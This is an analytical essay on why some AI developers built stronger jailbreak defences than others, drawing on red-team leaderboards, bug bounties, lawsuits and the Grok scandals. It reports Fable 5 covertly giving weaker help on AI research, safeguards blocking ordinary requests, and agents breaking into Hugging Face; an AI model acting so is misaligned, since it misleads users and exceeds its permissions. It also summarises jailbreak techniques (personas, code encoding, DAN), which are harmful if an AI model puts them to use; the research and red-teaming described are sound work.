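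Anthropic said it had put a quick and safe launch of the model first, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Programmers and office workers therefore got a better model earlier, but many scientists and security specialists got the older one. A small number of researchers could apply to use the model without the biology safeguards. The public got some protection in return. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

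The loudest complaints were about Fable 5 giving deliberately weaker help with some kinds of AI research without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protests from researchers, the company apologised and promised to make the limits visible, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The critics quoted there objected to being misled and to Anthropic restricting research that it does itself, so their anger is poor evidence that customers dislike defences against weapons misuse.

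Other people did object to ordinary blocking. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* cites Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at an institute within the Gates Foundation, who reported that the coding tool Claude Code had switched him to another model. The article describes such switches happening on a user's first message. The article is a weak source, but Anthropic's own staff made similar concessions. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined the company the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman.

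Fable 5 returned in July with stricter filters for coding and security, after the US government had ordered its suspension. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* warned that the filters could also catch programmers fixing faults in their own software. It mentioned a test on which the model's overall score had dropped by about 10 points since June, though it called the results mixed.

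Anthropic responded to some of this. Its next model, Claude Opus 5, switches to Opus 4.8 for security reasons less often than Fable 5 does, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The article describes a probe that reads the model's activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a second model, so customers were evidently using the lower-compute design by then. In August Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier, but its help page still advised against using the model for professional biology research or drug development.

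Customers are also charged for some blocked requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company tries to disrupt organised attacks on its safeguards by charging for requests that its biology classifier blocks before Claude has written anything. It does not charge for requests that its cybersecurity classifier blocks at the same stage, because false positives are more common with that classifier. If Opus then answers, the customer pays for that answer too, minus a credit for part of the extra processing.

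Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens, so a scientist who submitted a 100,000-token collection of papers might pay $1 for a refusal and then pay again for Opus to read the same papers. The classifiers check all of the model's input, including files and search results, so the passage that triggered the refusal could be one she had never seen. Businesses that build their own software on Claude also have to set up the switch to another model themselves.

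### Did customers leave?

There was no visible mass departure of customers. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, though growth had slowed from almost 150% in the second quarter.

Over-blocking may have contributed, but there were many other causes. thezvi lists Fable 5's data retention rule, disappointment with several Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and possibly the time of year. The retention rule makes it especially hard to isolate the effect of blocking, because Anthropic introduced both at the same launch. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* presented them to business buyers side by side. Fable 5 was also unavailable during the suspension, and Anthropic, short of computing power, had planned from the start to remove it from subscription plans after two weeks.

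Figures for customer loyalty don't show whether the defences drove customers away either. For every $100 a group of customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was spending about $900 by September 2026, even counting those who had left, according to The Indian Express. With growth like that, Anthropic could have lost every biologist it had without much effect on the total. The comparison also covers a whole year, most of it before Fable 5 existed. A drug company might have moved its laboratory work to a competitor while its programmers increased their use of Claude enough that the company's total spending with Anthropic still rose.

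Anthropic could estimate how much revenue the classifiers cost it. It knows which customers' requests triggered them often and which rarely, so it could compare what similar businesses in the two groups spent before and after it updated the biology classifier in August. A better test would be to make the classifiers slightly more or less cautious for customers chosen at random, though Anthropic would have to be sure that the less cautious setting was safe. It hasn't published results from either kind of test, and the public evidence is consistent with both no loss and a loss of 2% of revenue, which would be $600 million a year at annual revenue of $30 billion.

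### Bounties and salaries

The rewards that Anthropic advertises for jailbreaks are tiny compared with the cost of inference overhead. In the campaigns behind the new classifiers, the maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. Anthropic does not give the total it paid, but testers found 21 high-risk jailbreaks across the four systems. If each had earned $35,000, Anthropic would have paid $735,000, plus smaller sums for less successful attacks. A 1% overhead on $10 billion of annual inference spending costs $100 million a year.

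Nobody outside Anthropic knows what it spends on staff to defend against jailbreaks. Its paper on the new classifiers has 29 authors, in a company of about 5,300 people. If all 29 had worked on nothing else for a year, at an illustrative cost of $1 million each, the project would have cost $29 million. Many of them probably gave it only part of their time, but the list is unlikely to include everyone who answers complaints from blocked customers or decides who should get an exemption.

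The paper credits 14 of its authors with work on infrastructure, the systems that run the probes and classifiers on real traffic. This fits Karnofsky's view that getting a classifier into a product takes far more than research. The team learned that an ordinary software bug in those systems could work as a jailbreak.

Cutting the overhead from 5.3% to 1% on $10 billion of inference saves about $430 million a year, so the research would have paid for itself within a month even if it cost $29 million. The savings alone would have justified the project, without considering weapons risks, provided that the company had already decided to keep its classifiers. Otherwise, it could have saved more by switching them off.

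## Why do companies with similar customers differ so much in robustness?

If demand from business customers had been the main cause of jailbreak robustness, companies that compete for the same contracts, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, should have ended up with similar defences. Any of them that lacked a defence buyers insisted on would have had to add it or lose the contract.

In July 2026 FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, tested the flagship models of those three companies and of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the Google and xAI models and none for the other two.

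### FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. One gives the model a false persona, another puts the request into code, and another presents it as a missing passage in a technical manual. Software combined the techniques into complete attacks, each a template that could hold any forbidden request. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

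The requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each domain. Trying every attack on every request and model would have taken more than two million conversations, so FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. It moved on to 24 and then to all 72 only if the attack worked at least half the time. *AI Security Leaderboard* counts an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Anthropic's first trial was stricter, because a jailbreak had to get answers to all ten questions.

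| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The red-teamer did not tailor the expert-guided attacks to a specific model, yet 77% of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% were for Gemini. Someone who knew which techniques tend to work would have needed almost no searching to find a universal jailbreak for either model.

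The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. For Claude and GPT, $14,200 is a lower bound. Even if a thousand random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be three or four in a thousand, so an attacker who kept going might find a universal jailbreak for somewhat more money, or might never find one.

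The totals also don't show that Grok improved in biology. The expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did the same as Grok 4.3 or worse.

### Is the gap real?

FAR.AI used automated graders to judge whether attacks succeeded. When its staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The missed successes make every model look a little safer, but they can't explain a gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none. FAR.AI did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct. It also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which work better against strong defences but cost more to run.

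That omission matters for the two models with perfect scores. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in just six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). FAR.AI later found none for the same model. OpenAI's repairs may have worked, or FAR.AI's attacks may have been too simple to find what the institute had found. The institute could not test the repaired version properly.

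The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, also got past the safeguards of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in covert tests in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that each platform gave investigators usable information about an attack in under 12 hours. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms. Its result is compatible with FAR.AI's because a model can be a hundred times more expensive to jailbreak than its rival and still be jailbroken by professionals who have a day to work on it.

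FAR.AI has its own interests. It works on reducing AI risks and has received grants from Open Philanthropy, so it presumably wants companies to spend more on safeguards. It also red-teams leading models, and a large gap between companies is good publicity for that work. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that its chief executive, Adam Gleave, used to work at Google DeepMind and is on the board of METR, which supplied the idea behind Anthropic's safety framework. These ties could bias FAR.AI for or against any of the companies except xAI. But it published its method and showed each company the findings before release so that the company could correct errors.

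Testers with different interests have ranked the companies similarly. Cisco, which sells AI security, tested 15 models in conversations where the attacker adapted to refusals. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* gives attack success rates of 11% against Claude Opus 4.5, 25% against GPT-5.4 and 88% against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. The rate against Gemini 3 Pro was 73%, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). These models were older than the ones FAR.AI tested, and the attacks were not mainly about weapons.

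Surprisingly, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate in Cisco's results, about 8%, even though it did relatively badly against single requests. More than half of the models had a gap of at least 15 percentage points between the two kinds of test, so a buyer who looked at only one could easily pick the wrong supplier.

The security company F5 publishes a monthly index in which a higher score means that a model is harder to attack. In July 2026, it reported that the latest flagship models scored roughly 38% to 53% for capability, but from 16 to 93 out of 100 for security (F5, 2026). Competition had brought the companies close together on capability, which customers certainly pay for, but not on resistance to attack.

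### OpenAI's route to stronger safeguards

OpenAI adopted its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, three months after Anthropic adopted its policy. Under the April 2025 version, a model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help someone with basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

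By 2024, OpenAI's internal tests had shown that persistent questioning could get increasingly dangerous biological guidance from ChatGPT, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which reports on a Wall Street Journal investigation. The next year, employees predicted that the models might soon give meaningful help to people with little training in biology.

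In July 2025 OpenAI applied its High designation for the first time, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI added a fast classifier that flagged any biology content and passed it to a slower model, which checked whether the exchange was dangerous. Anthropic's later two-stage design uses the same idea. In August 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-5 the High designation and similar protection.

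OpenAI gave capability as the reason both times. It admitted it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but it followed its framework and acted anyway, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

Some of the evidence that worried companies came from SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, which had developed a test of 322 difficult questions about why virology experiments go wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and recent models scored between 55% and 61%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* says such results influenced the decisions to add safeguards. The test has no obvious use to a bank or an office worker choosing a chatbot. Without it, companies might have recognised the danger later, or needed stronger evidence before spending money on safeguards.

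The evidence was mixed, however. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants who had little experience of biology, only four of those with help from a model completed the core tasks for producing a virus, compared with five of those who had only the internet. The trial appeared in February 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had strengthened their safeguards, and none of the three removed those safeguards in response.

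OpenAI also paid outsiders to look for weaknesses. In July 2025 it offered $25,000 to the first person who could get ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions with a single universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first team that could do it with several. It made the same offer for GPT-5. The sums are close to what Anthropic paid at the time. They are trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, so they are better evidence of what it wanted to protect than of how much it spent. Staff from Britain's AI Security Institute also attacked both systems. According to Davies in *State of Jailbreaks*, they helped OpenAI fix the weaknesses they found, as they did for Anthropic's classifiers.

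Customers did matter, but as a reason to limit safeguards. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's leaders did not want ChatGPT to refuse too many biology questions, because people in public health and drug development depended on it. This is a third-hand account of private discussions, and it doesn't rule out that other customers wanted more protection. But it fits the pattern at Anthropic, where scientists complained about being blocked and banks mostly asked about their data.

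### From germs to hacking

The case is less clear for cyberattacks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. In September it placed GPT-6 Astra in the framework's top category, "Critical". It gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, and the version on general sale refused advanced requests.

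OpenAI says it gave Astra extra protection because the model can, among other things, find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company wanted to prevent harm from the model's own misbehaviour as well as from misuse. It had reason to worry about misbehaviour, because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July. Some of the spending went on isolating and monitoring the model inside OpenAI, which has little to do with jailbreaks. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks and claims the model is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

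According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company sold Astra to businesses through its own service and through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Like the banks that worked with Anthropic, those businesses are potential victims of cyberattacks, so they had their own reason to want the restrictions, even if OpenAI decided on them by following its framework. The framework explains the biology restrictions much better than customer demand does. Both may have contributed to the restrictions on hacking, and we can't tell from OpenAI's stated reasons how much each mattered.

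OpenAI and Anthropic have since committed larger sums, up to £200 million in total, to a related cause, Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. The government is adding £100 million, and Google DeepMind has offered research and access to its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. But the lab is also supposed to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines, a market all three companies want, so little of the money may go towards stopping jailbreaks.

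### Google, the awkward case

Google had both large business customers and safety staff, either of which might have produced a robust model. It sells Gemini to businesses through one of the world's biggest cloud services and employs many safety researchers at DeepMind. It has had a Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024 and, like OpenAI and Anthropic, strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a team led by Dawn Bloxwich investigates suspicious activity on DeepMind's models, and the company vets people who want its most advanced capabilities.

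The weak result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is a problem for both explanations. Google has large business customers, and it also has a safety team and a published framework. If either the customers or the safety work were enough to make a developer invest in jailbreak robustness, Google should have done about as well as Anthropic.

The age of the model doesn't explain much of the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro was older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but FAR.AI tested their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks for those either. FAR.AI credits the strong results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, beginning with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and ChatGPT agent in July. Google was adding safeguards in the same year, so it had about the same time to improve them.

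A more promising explanation is that Google concentrated on a different attack, prompt injection. Gray Swan, the start-up that Zico Kolter co-founded, began publishing its own comparison of models on 1 December 2026. Google had the two best models in its prompt injection test. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% within 15 attempts, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

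Google did less well in the same company's tests of jailbreaks for weapons. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives these chances that a single attempt will get past the safeguards:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Small differences in robustness matter because an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 attempts on chemical weapons would succeed at least once about 25% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and about 69% against Gemini 4 Neon.

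So Google was ahead on prompt injection, which mostly harms its customers, and behind OpenAI on jailbreaks, which mostly harm strangers. This is what we would expect if customers set Google's priorities. But Google also has its own reasons to defend against prompt injection, since it uses Gemini in its email and document services. The comparison is also rough, because the prompt injection and weapons results come from different versions of Gemini 4, and neither is the model that FAR.AI tested.

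Gray Swan also may not be fully independent of AI developers. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests and controls what it publishes, but it also runs private tests for AI developers, and it created 12 of its benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia, which releases models. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties would not explain why Google did so well on prompt injection.

Another possibility is that Google fixes problems when someone reports them but doesn't always keep them fixed. In 2025 FAR.AI found that many leading models would try to persuade people of extreme views when asked, without any jailbreak. It told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three reduced the problem in newer versions, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated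 the test and found that GPT and Claude had continued to improve while Gemini 3 Pro had become worse.

A relapse like that would be less likely if someone at Google had the job of stopping a launch over it. Holden Karnofsky says Anthropic's policy worked because it gave many departments the same goal and kept reminding them of it. Google's framework may have had less influence on daily work, but this is a guess, since Google's staff have not given a comparable account.

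Google may also have applied its strongest filters to a different range of requests. FAR.AI's requests include explosives and ordinary hacking, and a company that reserved its strongest filters for the worst biological threats would do badly on the rest. However, Claude Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks on explosives, even though Anthropic designed its original classifiers for weapons of mass destruction. Either the model's filters had come to cover far more than the policy required, or its refusal training accounted for much of its robustness.

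### xAI and Meta

xAI published a safety framework in 2025 and described using filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Grok 4.5's clean result for biology suggests that some of this work succeeded. The jailbreaks that remained in the other domains suggest that it went little further. In the cyber domain, FAR.AI's software could find a universal jailbreak for Grok for about $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

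Switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, an earlier Grok model, cut the success rate of Cisco's adaptive attacks from 88% to about 43%. Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or document from xAI showing this difference. A business that chose the faster mode to save money probably didn't know it was also less robust.

xAI seems to have improved quickly after the summer. Grok 4.3 scored 16 out of 100 on F5's index in July 2026, and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom in August, as F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reported. A later edition, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, gives Grok 4.7 a score of 93.3 in its high setting, slightly above Claude Opus 5. The index covers many kinds of attack, so this doesn't establish that Grok now resists requests about weapons. Still, if the improvement is real, neither cost nor difficulty had been much of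 an obstacle before.

It is hard to tell why xAI changed its mind, if it did, because F5's figures would look the same under several explanations. FAR.AI had sent the company its findings in July and then published them. Regulators were paying attention, and Grok had been through public scandals. A large customer could also have complained privately.

Meta is harder to classify, because for years it published the weights of its main models. In February 2025 it released a safety framework that covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Two months later it released LlamaFirewall, a set of free tools that detect jailbreaks and injected instructions and check the code that models write. Like Llama Guard before it, LlamaFirewall helps businesses that want a well-behaved product, but a person who downloads the model to misuse it can leave LlamaFirewall out. FAR.AI did not test any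 of Meta's models.

### Do weak defences cost sales?

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, provides the best-known test of whether users avoid models that are easy to jailbreak. In January 2025, Cisco reported that all 50 harmful requests it tried had got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model, released days earlier. In September, an official evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

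Almost all of that growth came after Cisco's warning, so the warning evidently didn't deter many people. But the growth came before the official evaluation, so it can't show how people reacted to that. Downloads are also free, and one company may download a model many times without using it. People had many other reasons to want DeepSeek's models, including a low price and the ability to run them on their own computers. At most, the figures show that weak safeguards did not outweigh those advantages for many users.

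Companies have continued to release such models. F5 found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 for capability but scored only 47 out of 100 for security. In Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, the most vulnerable model was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which attackers compromised 94.3% of the time. Resistance to prompt injection protects the business using the model, and Nvidia sells mainly to businesses. If even this weakness doesn't stop a company with such customers from releasing a model, indifference to weapons jailbreaks is less surprising. However, a business can add its own filters to a model it hosts.

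Some users have good reasons to prefer weak safeguards. FAR.AI used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the dangerous requests for its leaderboard, and it rated them with three other open-weight models, because the commercial models often refused. Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were studying a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. After an experience like that, an agency might well choose a model that refuses less.

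There are signs that buyers are interested in robustness. On the same day that Gray Swan launched its tracker, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index meant to help people choose a model. The index scores models on refusing harmful requests, including disguised ones, and on answering harmless requests about the same subjects, with more weight on the refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) says that the company's industry partners identified the harms that concerned them most, and that the index starts with those that almost everyone condemns. The index accompanied a list of risks to businesses, drawn up with Nvidia and Microsoft, that includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as well as data leaks and bias.

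This is some of the best evidence so far that business buyers may come to compare models on weapons jailbreaks. But most of the named partners sell AI, computing or security, so they may be anticipating demand as much as reporting it. The index may affect sales in 2027, but it appeared some 18 months after Anthropic and OpenAI had put their layered defences in place, so it can't have caused those investments.

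### Five companies in a table

The table compares the companies' customers, policies and results on the two tests that cover most of the companies. The customer descriptions are rough because all the companies sell to businesses to some extent.

| Company | Main customers | First safety framework | Universal jailbreaks in *AI Security Leaderboard* | Success of adaptive attacks in Cisco's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
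| Anthropic | Mostly businesses | 2023 | 0 | 11–16% |
| OpenAI | Consumers and businesses | 2023 | 0 | 25% (GPT-5.4) |
| Google | Consumers and businesses | 2024 | 249 | 73% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| xAI | Mostly consumers | 2025 | 448 | 88% (Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off) |
| Amazon | Mostly businesses | 2025 | Not tested | About 8% (Nova 2 Lite) |

A company's customers don't explain FAR.AI's results well. Anthropic and OpenAI built their businesses on different groups of customers and got the same score, while Google, which sells to both groups, did far worse. All the companies have a safety framework, but the date they adopted it fits the results better, since the two earliest adopters have the most robust models. They had longer to turn their promises into working defences, which may explain the difference. Or perhaps their leaders were more worried about misuse from the start, and so adopted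 a framework early and built strong defences.

Amazon is an exception to this pattern in Cisco's test. It adopted a framework late and sells mainly to businesses, yet its Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate. This is only modest evidence that commercial demand improves robustness, because Nova 2 Lite is a small model that did relatively badly against single requests. Like some models in the MLCommons test, it may have misunderstood the attacks rather than resisted them.

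With so few companies, a trait can easily match robustness by coincidence. Suppose exactly two of the four companies in FAR.AI's test share a trait unrelated to robustness, such as having a founder who likes chess. There are six possible pairs, so the chance that those two are the robust companies is one in six. Anyone who tried a dozen such traits would expect about two to match by luck. Anthropic and OpenAI are also not fully separate cases, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and the two companies have drawn on many of the same methods and people.

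Google had large business customers, safety researchers and a written framework, but these were not enough to give it strong defences against weapons jailbreaks by mid-2026. The comparison can't rule out that customers contributed something at OpenAI or Anthropic. But anyone who thinks customers were the main cause needs to explain why Google's, many of them presumably the same companies, did not have the same effect.

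## Do public scandals make AI companies spend on robustness?

Fear of scandal might explain spending on robustness that customer demand doesn't. Bad publicity costs a company little unless customers leave, victims sue, regulators impose fines, employees resign or investors lose confidence. These losses encourage different defences. Customers mostly react to failures they have seen, and courts to injuries that someone can prove. Employees and investors can object to a danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet, so they are the most likely to punish a company for weak protection against an attack that has never happened.

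### ChatGPT and Bing

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users were sharing jailbreaks online. In the best known, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), users told the chatbot to play a character without rules. OpenAI repeatedly changed ChatGPT so that known versions stopped working, but users kept writing new ones. ChatGPT still gained users extremely fast, so the jailbreaks evidently weren't driving many people away.

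Microsoft had a more embarrassing start with the chatbot it added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In a two-hour conversation, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. He had pressed it to describe its darker side but hadn't used anything like DAN. The day after his column appeared, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, explaining that long conversations could confuse the model. It began relaxing the limit within days. The limit was quick and cheap to impose, and it probably hindered some jailbreaks that needed a long conversation. But it also made the chatbot less useful, which gave Microsoft a reason to drop the limit once public attention faded.

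### Grok's offensive posts

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network, so its failures are unusually visible. In July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler, as Burke (2025) reported in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*. xAI started deleting the posts and announced that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

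Musk and xAI gave several explanations. Musk first wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which would make the episode something like a jailbreak. xAI then blamed an update that mistakenly gave Grok some old instructions for 16 hours. It removed the old code, reorganised the system and published Grok's new standing instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Maginative reported that Musk also wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through those instructions, but there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model.

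Only Musk's first explanation has much to do with robustness, and xAI's repairs mostly addressed the second. Removing a bad instruction can stop a chatbot from praising Hitler without making it harder for users to get help with explosives. A year later, FAR.AI still found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for a newer version of Grok.

xAI may have lost a customer for a while because of the scandal. The General Services Administration, which buys software for US government agencies, dropped a planned deal for Grok, according to a Wired report covered by FedScoop. Two of Wired's sources believed the posts were the reason. But in September the agency made Grok available to the government for 42 cents, according to Fortune (2025). More than 30 advocacy groups had urged officials to keep it out of federal systems. At that price, the original deal can't have been worth much in immediate revenue,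 although xAI may have hoped for larger sales later.

Days after the posts, xAI announced a $200 million Defense Department contract, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Admin Gives Musk’s Antisemitic AI Massive Contract*. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, from Senator Warren's office, describes a letter in which she cited the posts and questioned xAI's record. Officials had presumably been discussing the contract before the posts appeared, so the contract doesn't prove that they thought the posts were harmless. But it suggests that a company can have a spectacular public failure without losing an important customer.

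### Images that needed no jailbreak

A more serious scandal followed in late 2025 and early 2026, when users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and it did. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images alone at 23,000 or more. Musk again suggested that users had tricked the model. In a statement quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), he said that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes do something unexpected and that the company would fix any such bug immediately.

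People could get sexualised images from Grok simply by asking. In mid-January, nine Reuters reporters gave it clothed photographs of themselves and each other and told it that the subjects had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests. In 17 of those cases, the reporters had told it that they would use the images to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. Their companies built this defence without a scandal of this kind, though they may have done so to avoid one.

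X first restricted image editing to paying users, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Fewer people could then make such images, but the ability became part of a paid product. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from undressing real people, as Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The fix was much more thorough for public posts than for private use. The flood of images in public posts subsided, but at the end of the month Grok's separate chatbot still complied with 29 of 43 requests from the Reuters reporters. That is 67%, down from 82% in the first test, though with so few requests the drop could be chance.

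Legal pressure explains the response better than lost customers do. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. X announced restrictions two days after the investigation began, and some applied only in places where the images were illegal. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, later stopped Grok's separate service from producing pornographic images for people with UK internet addresses. A company worried mainly about its reputation would have little reason to limit restrictions by location.

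The law was only part of the explanation, however. Ofcom says gaps in the law left it with no power to investigate how people created illegal images with the separate service, yet the company restricted that service after talks with the regulator. Ofcom also says the company blocked images of real people in revealing clothes there in January. Some of the Reuters reporters were in Britain, so either the block came after their tests or it didn't work very well.

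These images seriously harmed people who had never used Grok, so the company was responding to more than embarrassment. The public could see the images, and the victims could recognise themselves and complain. Someone who gets help with a weapon in a private conversation leaves nothing comparable for journalists or regulators to find.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, claiming wrongful death, negligence and a defective product, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times but that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards, according to The Decoder.

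The parents' suit also says their son got around the safeguards, according to Storyboard18, so the dispute is largely about who was responsible. If he did, this was a jailbreak, although he was a teenager in distress rather than a skilled attacker. OpenAI says that bypassing safeguards broke its terms of use, but it has also admitted that the safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", as quoted by The American Bazaar. A user might therefore weaken them just by continuing to talk.

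OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the parents sued. The company wrote that it had planned to discuss the subject after its next major update, but that recent cases made it important to share more now. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting better at knowing when you need real human support*, OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier had sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was and said it was adjusting the point at which protections start. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised to introduce parental controls within a month and to send sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before answering.

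*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that by late October, OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut answers that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. OpenAI could not have recruited the experts, retrained the model and tested it in the two months since the suit without some preparation, and it says the work had already begun. The lawsuit probably sped up work that was already under way and led the company to announce more. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* says the company will keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation", but a defendant would be expected to say this.

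Most of this work helps ChatGPT recognise a person in distress rather than resist someone determined to deceive it, though some of it may do both. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT short safety summaries of earlier conversations so that it could notice a danger that no single message reveals. OpenAI reports that in tests of the model GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases where the user might harm others. An attacker who splits a forbidden request across several conversations also relies on ChatGPT failing to connect them, but OpenAI's figures don't measure how well the summaries would work against such an attack.

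The lawsuits now also cover harm to people other than the chatbot's user. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the accused attacker. If such cases succeed, developers will have to take into account some of this harm, which they could previously ignore.

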